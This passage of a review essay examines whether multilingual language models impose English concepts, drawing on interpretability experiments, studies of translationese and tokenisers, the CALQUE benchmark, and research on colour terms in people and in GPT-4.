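The researchers could change the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and replacing the language features changed only the language. The researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength, so their diagram of the process probably left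 out part of it. But the answer changed at a similar strength in all three languages.

Anthropic also compared which features responded to paragraphs and which responded to their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that larger models share more features across languages.

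English still had a special position. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French and Chinese equivalents, which relied more on features specific to those languages. Anthropic described the shared features as genuinely multilingual, with English as the default output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* likewise found fewer features marking the dominant language than marking the others, as if English needed less of a signal. An English default would explain much of what the logit lens finds. If a neutral concept of largeness connects most directly to the English word, the logit lens will return English when it is applied before the language-specific features have acted.

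### Shared concepts during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, saved at successive points in training. They used 398 nouns and averaged each concept over up to 42 language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the translation being tested. For most language pairs, inserting the averaged vector produced the intended word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often, from early in training. Early versions should have failed the test if the shared space had formed only gradually out of separate languages.

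The researchers also compared these averages with vectors from prompts in which the model simply copied an English word. English made up half of EuroLLM's text for the first 90 per cent of training, so if its concepts were essentially English, the English vectors should have worked best. They did at first when the answer had to be in English, though the averages worked nearly as well. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English vectors did no better than the averages and sometimes worse. This is better evidence for neutrality than the original experiment, because it compares English directly with a mixture that contains no English.

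Inserting the averages improved translation into English the most, into Chinese less, and into Russian the least. This suggests that languages with more training text are better connected to the shared space.

Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the gains did not reflect better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado". With the averaged vector, it gave "attorney", which was scored as correct. The translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model had copied French "tour" unchanged, but with the averaged vector it gave "tower". Körner and colleagues explain that when only one language combines certain meanings in a single word, averaging over many languages leaves the most widely shared meaning and removes the others.

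This limits what averaging can show about whether models impose English categories. The most important cases are those in which one language groups things differently from the rest, and averaging tends to erase those differences. If a model's ordinary French vectors encoded a distinctively French concept, the averaged vector would not contain it. The experiment also tested only the translation of single nouns.

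### Word order

English could also influence grammar. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used activation patching to find when models choose the word order of a translation. In one prompt, the model had to translate "green car" into French, where the noun comes first, and in another, "red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. The expected next word in the French translation was "voiture" (car).

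Researchers copied vectors from the Dutch run into the French run of Llama 3. From layer 14, the model began with "verte", French for "green" but in the Dutch position. From layer 17, it began with "groene", Dutch for "green", and from layer 19, with "rode", Dutch for "red". The model therefore determined word order first, then language, then concept. Average results followed this sequence in eight of nine combinations of three models and three grammatical constructions. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. The effect on word order alone was small, raising the probability of the relevant words by at most 10 percentage points.

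The logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of two of the three models, but in the word order of the target language. When Llama 3 translated the German for "red apple" into French, for instance, the middle layers favoured "apple" over "red", because the noun comes first in French. The study concludes that English is "a conceptual anchor rather than a syntactic one". The third model, mGPT, was trained on a balanced mix of languages and showed no English in its middle layers.

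Each prompt included a finished translation with the same construction, so the models could have picked up the word order from the example. Word order also differs from the grammatical distinctions that are most central to linguistic relativity. A model can put a French adjective in the right place without tracking whether a Tamil "we" includes the person addressed.

### Limits to sharing

If models stored all their knowledge in a neutral space, a fact learned in one language would be available in every other. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites evidence that this transfer often fails. Models with about 7 billion parameters could recall more than three times as many facts in at least one language as in a typical language. Larger models also failed to recall facts from Wikipedia when answering in a language whose Wikipedia edition lacked them.

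*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that when researchers made a model forget facts in one language, it often partly forgot them in others, even when the languages used different scripts. Knowledge therefore seems to be partly shared across languages. When a model fails to recall a fact in another language, the fact may sometimes be stored in the model but hard to retrieve in that language.

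In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue that it is a mistake to assume that some concepts, such as honorifics and the small words speakers use to manage a conversation, correspond across languages without loss. An honorific marks a social relation that another language may have no regular way of marking, so a model may have no common concept to find. The patching experiments do not address this objection, because they used words with ready translations.

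### Adding a second language moves English concepts

If the shared space belonged to no single language, concepts should have the same positions in it whichever languages a model had learned. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and the others learned English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All had the same design, tokeniser and training procedure.

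The researchers asked whether a second language changes how a model represents English. They used 1,000 English concepts from areas such as kinship, food and religion, and 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individual versus collective. A model trained on both Chinese and English, for instance, might place "wedding dress" closer to red than a model trained only on English would.

Separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so their vectors cannot simply be compared number by number. To line up two models, A and B, the researchers took 3,000 other, common English words and found the rotation W that brought the words' vectors in A as close as possible to those in B:

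W* = argmin ‖X_A W − X_B‖, with WᵀW = I

X_A and X_B are tables of the 3,000 words' vectors, one word per row. The condition WᵀW = I restricts W to rotations and reflections, which leave every distance and angle within A unchanged. The 1,000 test concepts were not used to find W, so good agreement on common words did not guarantee good agreement on the test concepts.

For each contrast, the researchers drew a direction u from one endpoint to the other and measured how far along it each concept lay. The disagreement between two models is the average difference in these positions:

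D = (1/1000) Σ_w |x_w^A · u^A − x_w^B · u^B|

Here x_w is the vector of concept w, after rotation in the case of model A.

Two models trained identically still disagree somewhat if they start from different random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. The researchers therefore measured the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds and subtracted it from the disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model. If the result, Δ, is positive, the English-only and bilingual models disagree more than two English-only models do on average.

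Adding a language means giving a model either more training in total or less English, so the researchers made four comparisons. Two of them used the same English documents for both models, and the other two used different documents.

| Matched quantity | English documents | Steps for English-only model | Steps for bilingual model | Median Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | 0.16 |
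| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | 0.32 |

The median was above zero in all four comparisons, though the estimates for some individual languages were very uncertain. The figures were higher when total training was matched, perhaps partly because the bilingual models' training included a smaller share of English. The difference was smaller but still present in the comparisons with equal amounts of English, which are more informative on this point.

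The researchers also fitted a new rotation at each of the 12 layers. The average difference was small at the input, rose to a peak in the middle layers and then declined, though not to its initial level. The peak remained when they gave all the vectors the same length. In other models, languages share most in the middle layers, so it makes sense that a second language would affect English most strongly there.

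Other languages therefore influence English concepts too. This counts against a fully neutral space, because the position of a concept depends on which languages the model has learned, and against the idea that English concepts stay fixed while other languages attach to them. More plausibly, each language shifts the shared concepts, probably in rough proportion to its share of the training text. These bilingual models were trained on equal shares of both languages. In a model trained as unevenly as Llama-2, English could shift Chinese concepts a great deal, while Chinese would presumably shift English ones very little.

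The evidence for this picture is still limited. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual combination with only one seed, so the movement of any particular concept could be chance. They also wrote the 50 contrasts themselves. Their conclusion that the layers amplify the difference depends on the measure. When they compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead of its position on the contrasts, the average difference beyond the baseline fell from 0.029 in the initial token vectors to 0.015 after processing by the layers. The models were also very small by current standards. The researchers examined only the models' internal vectors, and nobody has shown that the bilingual models would write anything different about wedding dresses.

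### Comparing 81 languages through two models

Wang and colleagues used models' vectors to study the languages themselves. For each of 81 languages, they calculated how dissimilar every pair of 196 concepts was and ranked the pairs. They then compared the rankings of two languages:

d = 1 − ρ

Here ρ is the rank correlation, so d is 0 when the two orders are identical and 1 when they are unrelated. The average d was 0.910 in one model, multilingual BERT, and 0.932 in the other, XLM-R. Languages therefore resembled one another only slightly, though more than when the researchers shuffled the concepts at random.

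In multilingual BERT, the average was 0.874 for social and cultural concepts and 0.924 for nature and motion. XLM-R showed a similar gap. The social and cultural group included numbers, colours and words for time, so its lower average may come partly from number words, which form much the same series in many languages. Less closely related languages differed more in every group. For social and cultural concepts, differences also grew with the geographic distance between the languages' speakers.

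These vectors are uncertain evidence about languages because they also reflect how the models learned. An English-shaped space could make languages look too similar, while scarce training text could make them look too different, since a poorly learned language has noisy vectors that don't closely match those of any other language. Wang and colleagues had to exclude Javanese because more than half its words had identical vectors. Spelling could also make related languages look similar in meaning, since the models build words from pieces that such languages often share. The measure of relatedness was also based on word forms.

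The vectors also came from single words without context and from the models' final layers. In the models that other researchers have examined layer by layer, languages separate again in the final layers, so the comparison may miss much of whatever the languages share in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues propose checking their result against people's judgements. They predict that speakers of different languages will agree more about how social and cultural concepts relate than about how concepts of nature and motion relate.

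## The view that English enters through text, tokenisers and phrasing

Supporters of a third view argue that translated text, tokenisers and English habits of phrasing explain most of what looks like English concepts. On this view, a model may have the right concept and still process it poorly or word it as an English speaker would. For example, the misuse of "cravate" that Badanin and colleagues found could have come from badly translated training text rather than from an English concept.

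### Translated training text

Even competent translations differ from text that people write directly in a language. Linguists call the unnatural features of translated text translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives a Swedish example. The literal translation of "a silly thing happened" is "en fånig sak hände". Swedish readers can understand this, but "något fånigt hände" (something silly happened) is more natural.

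Models are probably trained on a great deal of such text. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched web pages collected between 2017 and 2020 and found 6.4 billion distinct sentences, in 90 languages, that had a translation elsewhere on the web. On average, a sentence and its translations covered 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, which suggests that machines produced most of the widely translated text. Most of the sentences the researchers sampled from this text came from shallow articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that seemed to have been written first in English.

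A model can pick up traces of another language from English translations alone. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text that another model had translated from one of 24 languages. The small models were never exposed to the original languages, so they could not have transferred anything from them internally. Models trained on a gigabyte of text judged English grammar better when the source language's syntax was closer to that of English (a correlation of 0.61). Models also predicted translations better when the source language was syntactically similar to that of their training text, though this correlation was only about 0.25 in magnitude and shared subject matter may account for some of it. For instance, models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil did relatively well on translations from neighbouring Telugu,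 perhaps because the same names appear in all three.

That experiment tested translation into English, but the third view depends on translation out of English. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, tested this direction in Swedish. Swedes compare "apples and pears", not "apples and oranges", and models learned to prefer such idiomatic wording more slowly than they learned grammar. When Kunz then trained the models to follow instructions with examples machine-translated from English, the models quickly lost much of this preference, while their performance on grammar declined only slightly. Developers often use translated examples because most languages have few native ones.

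Training examples can also keep a model from using natural wording that it can produce. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model translated "cats suffer night blindness" into Chinese with 遭受, a literal equivalent of "suffer" that Chinese speakers do not normally use for diseases. After being asked to polish the translation, it used the natural 患上 instead. When GPT-4 polished its own English-to-Chinese translations, the share with substantial translationese fell from 43 to 25 per cent, so it could write more natural Chinese than it did when simply asked to translate. Professional translators also examined examples from a widely used training set. In 40.4 per cent of the English–Chinese examples, they found unnatural wording in more than a fifth of the text.

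English can also enter through the prompt. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann gave smaller models pairs of Swedish translations of film subtitles, one literal and one idiomatic. The models often preferred the literal version, and did so more often when the prompt included the English original.

### Tokenisers

A tokeniser that keeps most English words whole may split words in other languages into several pieces. The model then has to combine the pieces before it can use the word, and the text reaches the model's input or output limit sooner. The splitting also changes any measurement that counts tokens.

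In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) show how large this last effect can be. They asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian and specified the answer language. For English questions, Norwegian answers had 52 per cent fewer words than English answers but only 25 per cent fewer tokens. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions had a fifth fewer words than English answers to English questions, but 31 per cent more tokens. The researchers capped answer length in tokens, and the answers that broke off mid-sentence were concentrated in Norwegian. Somebody comparing the texts could mistake this for a difference in how models reason in the two languages.

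However, tokenisers cannot explain all of the difference, because even answers written in English were 37 per cent shorter when the question was in Norwegian.

Failing to keep track of which thing is which would be more serious than giving a shorter answer. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, using pictures of two coloured shapes. In one example, the picture shows a cyan cube and a yellow cone, and the text says that the cyan object contains item P and the yellow object contains item I. The question is which item the cone contains. To answer, the model must find the cone's colour in the picture and match it to an item in the text, a process called binding. The researchers varied the languages of the text and the question independently.

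They measured accuracy and also the strength of the binding, which is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong items. The model, LLaVA-1.5-OV-7B, gave these results:

| Language of text | Language of question | Accuracy | Binding strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.5% | 5.45 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 98.5% | 4.95 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 97.5% | 4.55 |
| English | Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 |
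| Mandarin | Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 |

Accuracy fell by less than a tenth between the first row and the last, while binding strength fell by almost half. The researchers also swapped the model's internal vectors for the two objects. The swap did the most damage around layer 15 when the text and question were in the same language, and around layer 20 when they were in different languages, which suggests that the model needed extra processing to connect the text and the question when their languages differed.

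Performance declines here, but the errors don't follow an English pattern. All four languages have words for yellow and cone, and the correct item is the same in each. A wrong answer names the other object's item, which is no more English than the correct one. Researchers who reported only the decline from English to Arabic could easily present it as evidence of English-centred concepts.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the tokeniser. Including the image, prompts averaged 1,450 tokens in English, 1,520 in French, 1,720 in Mandarin and 1,850 in Arabic, and 12 per cent of the Arabic prompts exceeded the model's limit and lost some of their content. But they did not change the tokeniser, and languages with higher token counts may also have had less training text. Their discussion of tokenisers also puts the loss of binding strength for Arabic alone at 2.55, whereas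 their main results imply 0.90. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed its strongest binding with English text and an Arabic question, which is hard to explain if token count is the main cause.

### The English accent

Even fluent text can follow English habits. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, had six models write descriptions of 3,722 subjects from Wikipedia in English, French and Chinese, and compared them with human-written articles in each language. They compared whole collections because any one sentence may be acceptable, so a single text seldom reveals an accent.

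The vocabulary score measures how far the models' word frequencies diverge from those of human writers. Llama-3.1 scored 26.8 in English, close to the 23.1 between two sets of human texts. In Chinese it scored 33.3, against 25.9 for human texts. The syntax score compares sentences after converting each one into a tree of grammatical relations. The models differed from human writers in every language, including English, so a high score alone indicates that text is unnatural but doesn't establish that English influenced it.

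The evidence for English influence comes from particular constructions. The sequence of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times per 40,000 three-word sequences in human-written English, 10 times in human-written Chinese and 56 times in Llama-3.1's Chinese. Pairs of adjectives joined by a word for "and" appeared 37 times in human-written English, 4 times in human-written Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese.

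The quality of the non-English training text may matter more than the share of English. Qwen2, from a Chinese company, probably learned from more Chinese than Llama-3.1 did, yet its Chinese was less natural in vocabulary and syntax. Guo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers relied more on text generated by other models.

### The CALQUE benchmark

A more controlled test keeps a sentence's meaning constant and varies only its construction. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *I play of the cello* and named it CALQUE, after the linguists' term for an overly literal translation. It has 5,583 sentence pairs in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. The sentences describe everyday activities, things that happen to body parts, and sights, sounds and other sensations.

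Each comparison between English and another language uses four sentences:

| | English construction | French construction |
|---|---|---|
| In English | I play the cello | I play of the cello |
| In French | Je joue le violoncelle | Je joue du violoncelle |

A model that has learned both languages should prefer "I play the cello" in English and "Je joue du violoncelle" in French. Native speakers rated every pair, and the researchers kept only those in which the native construction sounded better.

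Models assign lower probabilities to longer sentences and to rarer words, so comparing raw probabilities would be unfair. The researchers used a corrected score:

SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log p_uni(S)] / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability the model assigns to sentence S, p_uni(S) is the probability S would have if each token appeared independently at its usual frequency, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. A model fails on a pair if it scores the sentence with the borrowed construction higher.

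The team tested 39 models, 28 of them centred on English and 11 with a stronger focus on another language. This selection gives the percentage of pairs on which each model failed:

| Model | English | French | Chinese | German | Japanese | Swedish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, smallest | 5.7 | 23.3 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 4, largest | 5.1 | 18.7 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 57.4 |
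| Swallow, Japanese focus | 6.2 | 28.9 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 37.8 | 50.7 | 72.6 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 4.4 | 24.3 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 70.0 |

All 28 English-centred models preferred the literal Portuguese translation of "I washed my face", which keeps "my", to "Eu lavei o rosto" (I washed the face), which native speakers favour. Extra training in a language seems to help. Swallow, which had extra training in Japanese, failed less often in that language than the other three models in the table, but it still failed on more than a third of the pairs.

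Across four model families, the number of parameters had little association with preference for native constructions. How strongly native speakers preferred a construction was a better predictor. If models borrowed English constructions because they lacked the capacity to learn others, larger models should have done better. English-centred models from different developers also tended to do poorly on the same pairs, with correlations of roughly 0.76 to 0.84. These results are easier to explain by something the models have in common, such as similar training text.

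Some features of the test make the failure rates hard to interpret. The researchers looked for constructions among the mistakes of English-speaking language learners, and gave priority to types of mistake that a small model often preferred to the correction. This probably raised the failure rates outside English. Tokenisers may also still affect the corrected score. As Kunz warned in the Swedish study of idioms, the later pieces of a split word are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a sentence can score better when its words are split. Using a simpler score, Nakai and colleagues found a similar gap between English and other languages, but that score also averages over tokens.

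The score seems least reliable for models trained to follow instructions. One version of Gemma 4 failed on 6.2 per cent of English pairs before such training and 52.8 per cent afterwards. This is probably because the probability of an isolated sentence is a poor guide to a model trained for conversation, rather than because the model had started to assign higher probability to sentences like "I play of the cello".

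### The Japanese control

A failure rate of 46 per cent in Japanese is close to what guessing would produce. To distinguish the influence of English from generally weak Japanese, Nakai and colleagues wrote more Japanese sentences using constructions from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. They then compared cases where the meaning was the same and native speakers strongly preferred the Japanese construction to both the English one and the other foreign one.

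In Japanese, models often had a weaker preference for the native sentence when the alternative came from English than when it came from another foreign language. If the models were merely weak in Japanese, their preference should be about the same whichever language the alternative came from. This is the study's best evidence for an influence specific to English, though Japanese was the only language with such a control.

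The result does not show how English constructions enter a model's Japanese. The model might apply them through its shared space, or it might have learned them from Japanese text that people or machines had translated from English. Such text is presumably far more common than Japanese translated from Swedish, so both explanations predict the same result. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of translationese in the training text from transfer inside the model.

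### Where phrasing ends and meaning begins

A model that prefers the wrong construction "Je joue le violoncelle" may still have an accurate concept of what a cello is and what people do with it. Nakai and colleagues also removed pairs in which both sentences were natural but differed in meaning, such as "I had lunch" and "I ate at midday". CALQUE therefore measures English influence on wording, and a high failure rate does not show that a model has imposed an English category.

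Some linguists would reject such a sharp division. In construction grammar, the theory behind CALQUE, a construction is a pairing of form and meaning. English speakers say "I have a fly in my eye", which presents a person as having something. The Japanese equivalent means only that a fly has got into an eye. The two sentences present the same event differently, and if Slobin is right about thinking for speaking, English and Japanese speakers attend to different parts of it as they prepare to talk.

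In other cases the borrowed wording clearly crosses a boundary between categories. A literal Swedish translation of "poor little thing", said to comfort somebody, is "stackars lilla sak". English "thing" can refer affectionately to a person, but Swedish "sak" refers only to objects, so the translation sounds flippant or rude. Whoever produces it is using the English distinction between people and objects, and the error would count as imposition even if it came entirely from translated text.

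Speakers of different languages can also disagree about who did what in an ambiguous sentence. In "The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman", either the relative or the actor may have been drinking. English speakers tend to choose the actor, whereas Korean and Japanese speakers tend to choose the relative in equivalent sentences. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, now old, on such sentences. In Korean, every model chose the actor, as English speakers tend to, at least 87 per cent of the time. In Japanese, however, four of the five chose the relative more often than not.

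Korean and Japanese have similar word order, so a general English habit should have affected both. The English reading also links "who drank" to the closest noun, so the models may simply have been choosing the nearest noun in Korean, but that does not explain the Japanese results either. The researchers discarded more than half the answers in both languages because the models had misidentified the clause or failed to name either person.

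### What repairs should change

The three views imply different results if developers fixed a model's tokeniser or its training text. The clearest test of the training text's effect would be to replace translations with text originally written in each language, while keeping the share of English the same.

| View | A tokeniser that splits all languages equally | Native text in place of translations |
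|---|---|---|
| English shapes the shared space | Accuracy improves, but English categories remain | Wording improves, but categories still lean towards English |
| The shared space belongs to no language | Words connect to shared concepts more reliably, and the logit lens may find less English | Wording improves, while the concepts stay neutral |
| English enters through text, tokenisers and phrasing | The part of the gap caused by splitting disappears | English wording and apparent English categories both fade |

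Some changes to training have partly corrected unnatural phrasing. Li and colleagues made translations more natural by polishing the training examples or removing the worst ones. Guo and colleagues trained models to prefer native Chinese answers to versions translated into English and back. This reduced the syntactic divergence of Llama-3.1's answers to questions from 12.19 to 9.44 without lowering its score on a Chinese knowledge test, but the vocabulary of its answers hardly changed.

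These results support the third view's explanation of phrasing. They don't show whether it also explains categories, because neither team tested whether the repaired models drew distinctions differently. Both teams also changed their models only after most of the training was done. Tamo and colleagues had changed the language of a model's answers by retraining its last two layers, with little effect on the middle ones. Better Chinese wording could likewise leave an English-shaped space intact.

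A decisive experiment would be to train two models from scratch, one on translated text and one on native text, and compare them on a distinction such as the Hausa "in front of". But languages like Hausa may have too little native text to train the second model.

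## Colour terms and grammatical gender

Two of the best-known findings in research on linguistic relativity concern colour words and grammatical gender. Studies of people provide much stronger evidence for the colour finding. Colour is also a better test of whether models impose English categories, because English colour words have boundaries that a model could apply to Russian or Korean. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a model centred on English could only weaken whatever associations gender has in German or Spanish.

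### Where colour words agree and differ

Berlin and Kay showed speakers of 20 languages a chart of standard coloured chips and asked which chips each basic colour word covered and which chip was its best example. Most of the speakers lived near San Francisco and also knew English, so English might have influenced their answers. However, later work supports the main finding. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best examples of colour words in more than 110 languages cluster around the same white, black, red, green, yellow and blue.

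People agree much less about where a colour ends than about its typical shades. Toganas and colleagues asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades in any language they liked, and most chose Russian. For the green shades, 66 per cent of the answers were words for green. For the yellow shades, only 39 per cent were words for yellow, and the rest included brown, grey, beige and mustard. If a model correctly names a typical red in Korean, that is therefore weak evidence about whether it imposes English categories. Shades near the boundaries make a better test, because languages differ there and speakers hesitate.

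Two colours often seem easier to tell apart when they have different names than when they share one, even if the physical difference is the same, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. In 1984, Paul Kay and Willett Kempton looked for it in speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for green and blue. Wakui (2025) explains in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual* that observers judged the same colours in two tasks, one that encouraged them to think in categories and one that encouraged them to compare how the colours looked. Categorical perception appeared only in the first task. Names seem to have helped people make a difficult choice without changing what they saw.

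*Language and Color Perception* summarises work by Debi Roberson and colleagues with speakers of Himba, a language of northern Namibia with five colour terms. Himba speakers organised colours differently from speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, although the two languages have broadly similar colour categories. Roberson's team also tested Korean and English speakers on a boundary between two colour terms that exists in Korean but not in English. Only the Korean speakers showed categorical perception there. Both groups needed the same minimum difference to tell two colours apart, so the extra Korean term probably affected a later stage of judgement rather than how sharply Korean speakers see colour.

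### The Russian blues

English speakers can use "blue" for both a pale sky and a navy uniform. Russian has no single word for both, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this distinction makes Russian speakers faster at telling blues apart.

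Many earlier experiments had asked people to remember colours or to say which ones went together. Winawer and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that participants with no other basis for grouping two chips may do so simply because they would call both "green". The new task therefore had a correct answer. Participants saw one blue square above two others and had to indicate which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. All three squares stayed in view until the participant responded, so the task required little memory. The colours came from a series of 20 blues, and the wrong square had either the same Russian name as the right one or a different name.

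Participants did this task in three conditions: on its own, while silently repeating a string of digits, and while keeping a spatial pattern in mind. If people use colour words during the task, repeating digits should interfere with it. The spatial condition was included to check whether any distraction would have the same effect. After exclusions, 21 speakers of each language remained. The table gives the Russian speakers' average response times when the wrong square was close in colour to the right one.

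| Second task | Squares with different Russian names | Squares with the same Russian name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 ms | 1,288 ms |
| Spatial pattern | 1,162 ms | 1,270 ms |
| Repeating digits | 1,325 ms | 1,260 ms |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the squares had different Russian names. They kept this advantage during the spatial task but lost it when repeating digits. They also showed no advantage when the colours were far apart and the choice was easy. English speakers showed no such advantage in any condition, although when asked to sort the blues into "light" and "dark", they put the boundary in almost exactly the same place as Russian speakers did.

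*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* contrasts two explanations for such differences. Years of distinguishing two blues might permanently sharpen a person's perception of them, or the words might become active during the task and affect performance. The effect of repeating digits favours the second explanation. Participants were not preparing to speak, so the result goes somewhat beyond thinking for speaking, but the advantage still depended on having language available during the task.

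The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Several of the key comparisons only just reached statistical significance. When the colours were close and there was no second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate if the squares had different names (87 per cent) than if they shared a name (93 per cent). They may have answered faster on the different-name trials partly because they took less care, although Winawer and colleagues concluded from their other analyses that this did not explain the effect.

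### Later tests on people

Researchers have also looked for the influence of words by comparing the two halves of the visual field. What people see on their right goes first to the left hemisphere, which handles most language processing in most people. If words help people to tell colours apart, a boundary between colour terms should have more effect on the right. Gilbert and colleagues reported this pattern in English speakers in 2006. Brain Blogger's *What Color Is That?* (2013) lists two follow-ups, including one with Korean speakers in which Roberson and colleagues attributed categorical perception to verbal processing.

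Brain recordings seemed to show that language influences colour perception even earlier. Greek, like Russian, has separate words for light and dark blue. A 2009 study by Thierry and colleagues (abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*) linked these words to greater and faster discrimination of the two blues before people had paid attention to them. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* re-examined this evidence in three experiments and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

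*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) similarly challenges the Russian result. Russian speakers responded faster across the boundary between goluboy and green but not across the one between siniy and goluboy. The boundary between the two blues also shifted towards the lighter end when lighter shades appeared more often. It was still sharper than the boundary between "light blue" and "dark blue", so the Russian words mark a real division, though a less stable one than earlier work implied.

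Other evidence still supports an effect of colour terms on perception. In one experiment, 28 Greek speakers had to spot coloured shapes in a rapid sequence in which people often miss a target. They noticed contrasts between light and dark blue better than contrasts between greens, whereas 29 German speakers, who have one word for blue, did equally well with both. The researchers found the same advantage in 46 Russian speakers.

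Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, in *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, criticise much of this research for comparing only two languages and testing few people. Together, the experiments suggest that colour words can help people with difficult comparisons while the words are active in their minds. There is much less evidence that Russian or Greek permanently changes how its speakers see blue.

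### Colour names in GPT-4

Learning two words for blue can be enough to make an artificial neural network represent two shades of blue more distinctly. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compared "Russian" and "English" versions of a network designed to resemble the brain. The internal patterns for the two shades differed more in the Russian version (average dissimilarity 11.93) than in the English one (7.92). For greens, which both languages cover with one word, the figures were almost identical. But each copy of this network learned only one language, while a commercial language model has to learn both in the same weights, usually with far more English.

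If a model trained mostly on English imposed the English category "blue" on Russian, it would use one Russian word for nearly all blues or alternate between the two Russian words without a consistent boundary. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that could have revealed this. The researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for 15 basic colour names in English and 15 in Russian. They then gave it the computer codes for 330 standard colours and had it choose the best name for each from its list, ten times per colour. For comparison, 103 British participants and 51 Russian speakers saw the colours and chose from the same lists.

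GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues. It also separated two purples that English speakers often group together. The table shows how many of the 330 colours had each term as their most common answer.

| Russian term | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Siniy (darker blue) | 29 | 18 |
| Goluboy (lighter blue) | 26 | 33 |
| Fioletovyy (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| Lilovyy (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 used the two Russian terms for blue for about as many colours (51) as people did (55). The main difference was that it used goluboy for more colours and siniy for fewer. This does not look like English influence, since an English speaker has no reason to extend goluboy at the expense of siniy. GPT-4 also misplaced boundaries in English, choosing "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people chose it for only 15.

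To measure overall agreement, Marjieh and colleagues used a score that is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against people in English and 0.54 in Russian. Two groups of English speakers, tested in different studies, scored about 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. GPT-4 was clearly worse than people in both languages, and only slightly worse in Russian than in English.

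One weakness of the test is that it always gave GPT-4 a list containing both Russian words for blue. A model might use both words when choosing from a list, yet neglect one when writing freely. Russian is also one of the better-represented languages on the web, and people writing about language often use its two blues as an example. A model could do well on Russian and still fail on a colour boundary in Himba that few people have written about.

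### Colour vocabularies in models that see

GPT-4 received only colour codes, but Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed actual colours to models that accept images. They first used Berlin and Kay's 330 colour chips. Six models matched human naming 83 to 100 per cent of the time on the 111 chips that people name most consistently, and 64 to 83 per cent of the time on all 330, where the reference came from computational models of human colour naming. These models therefore also have most difficulty near the edges of categories, even in English.

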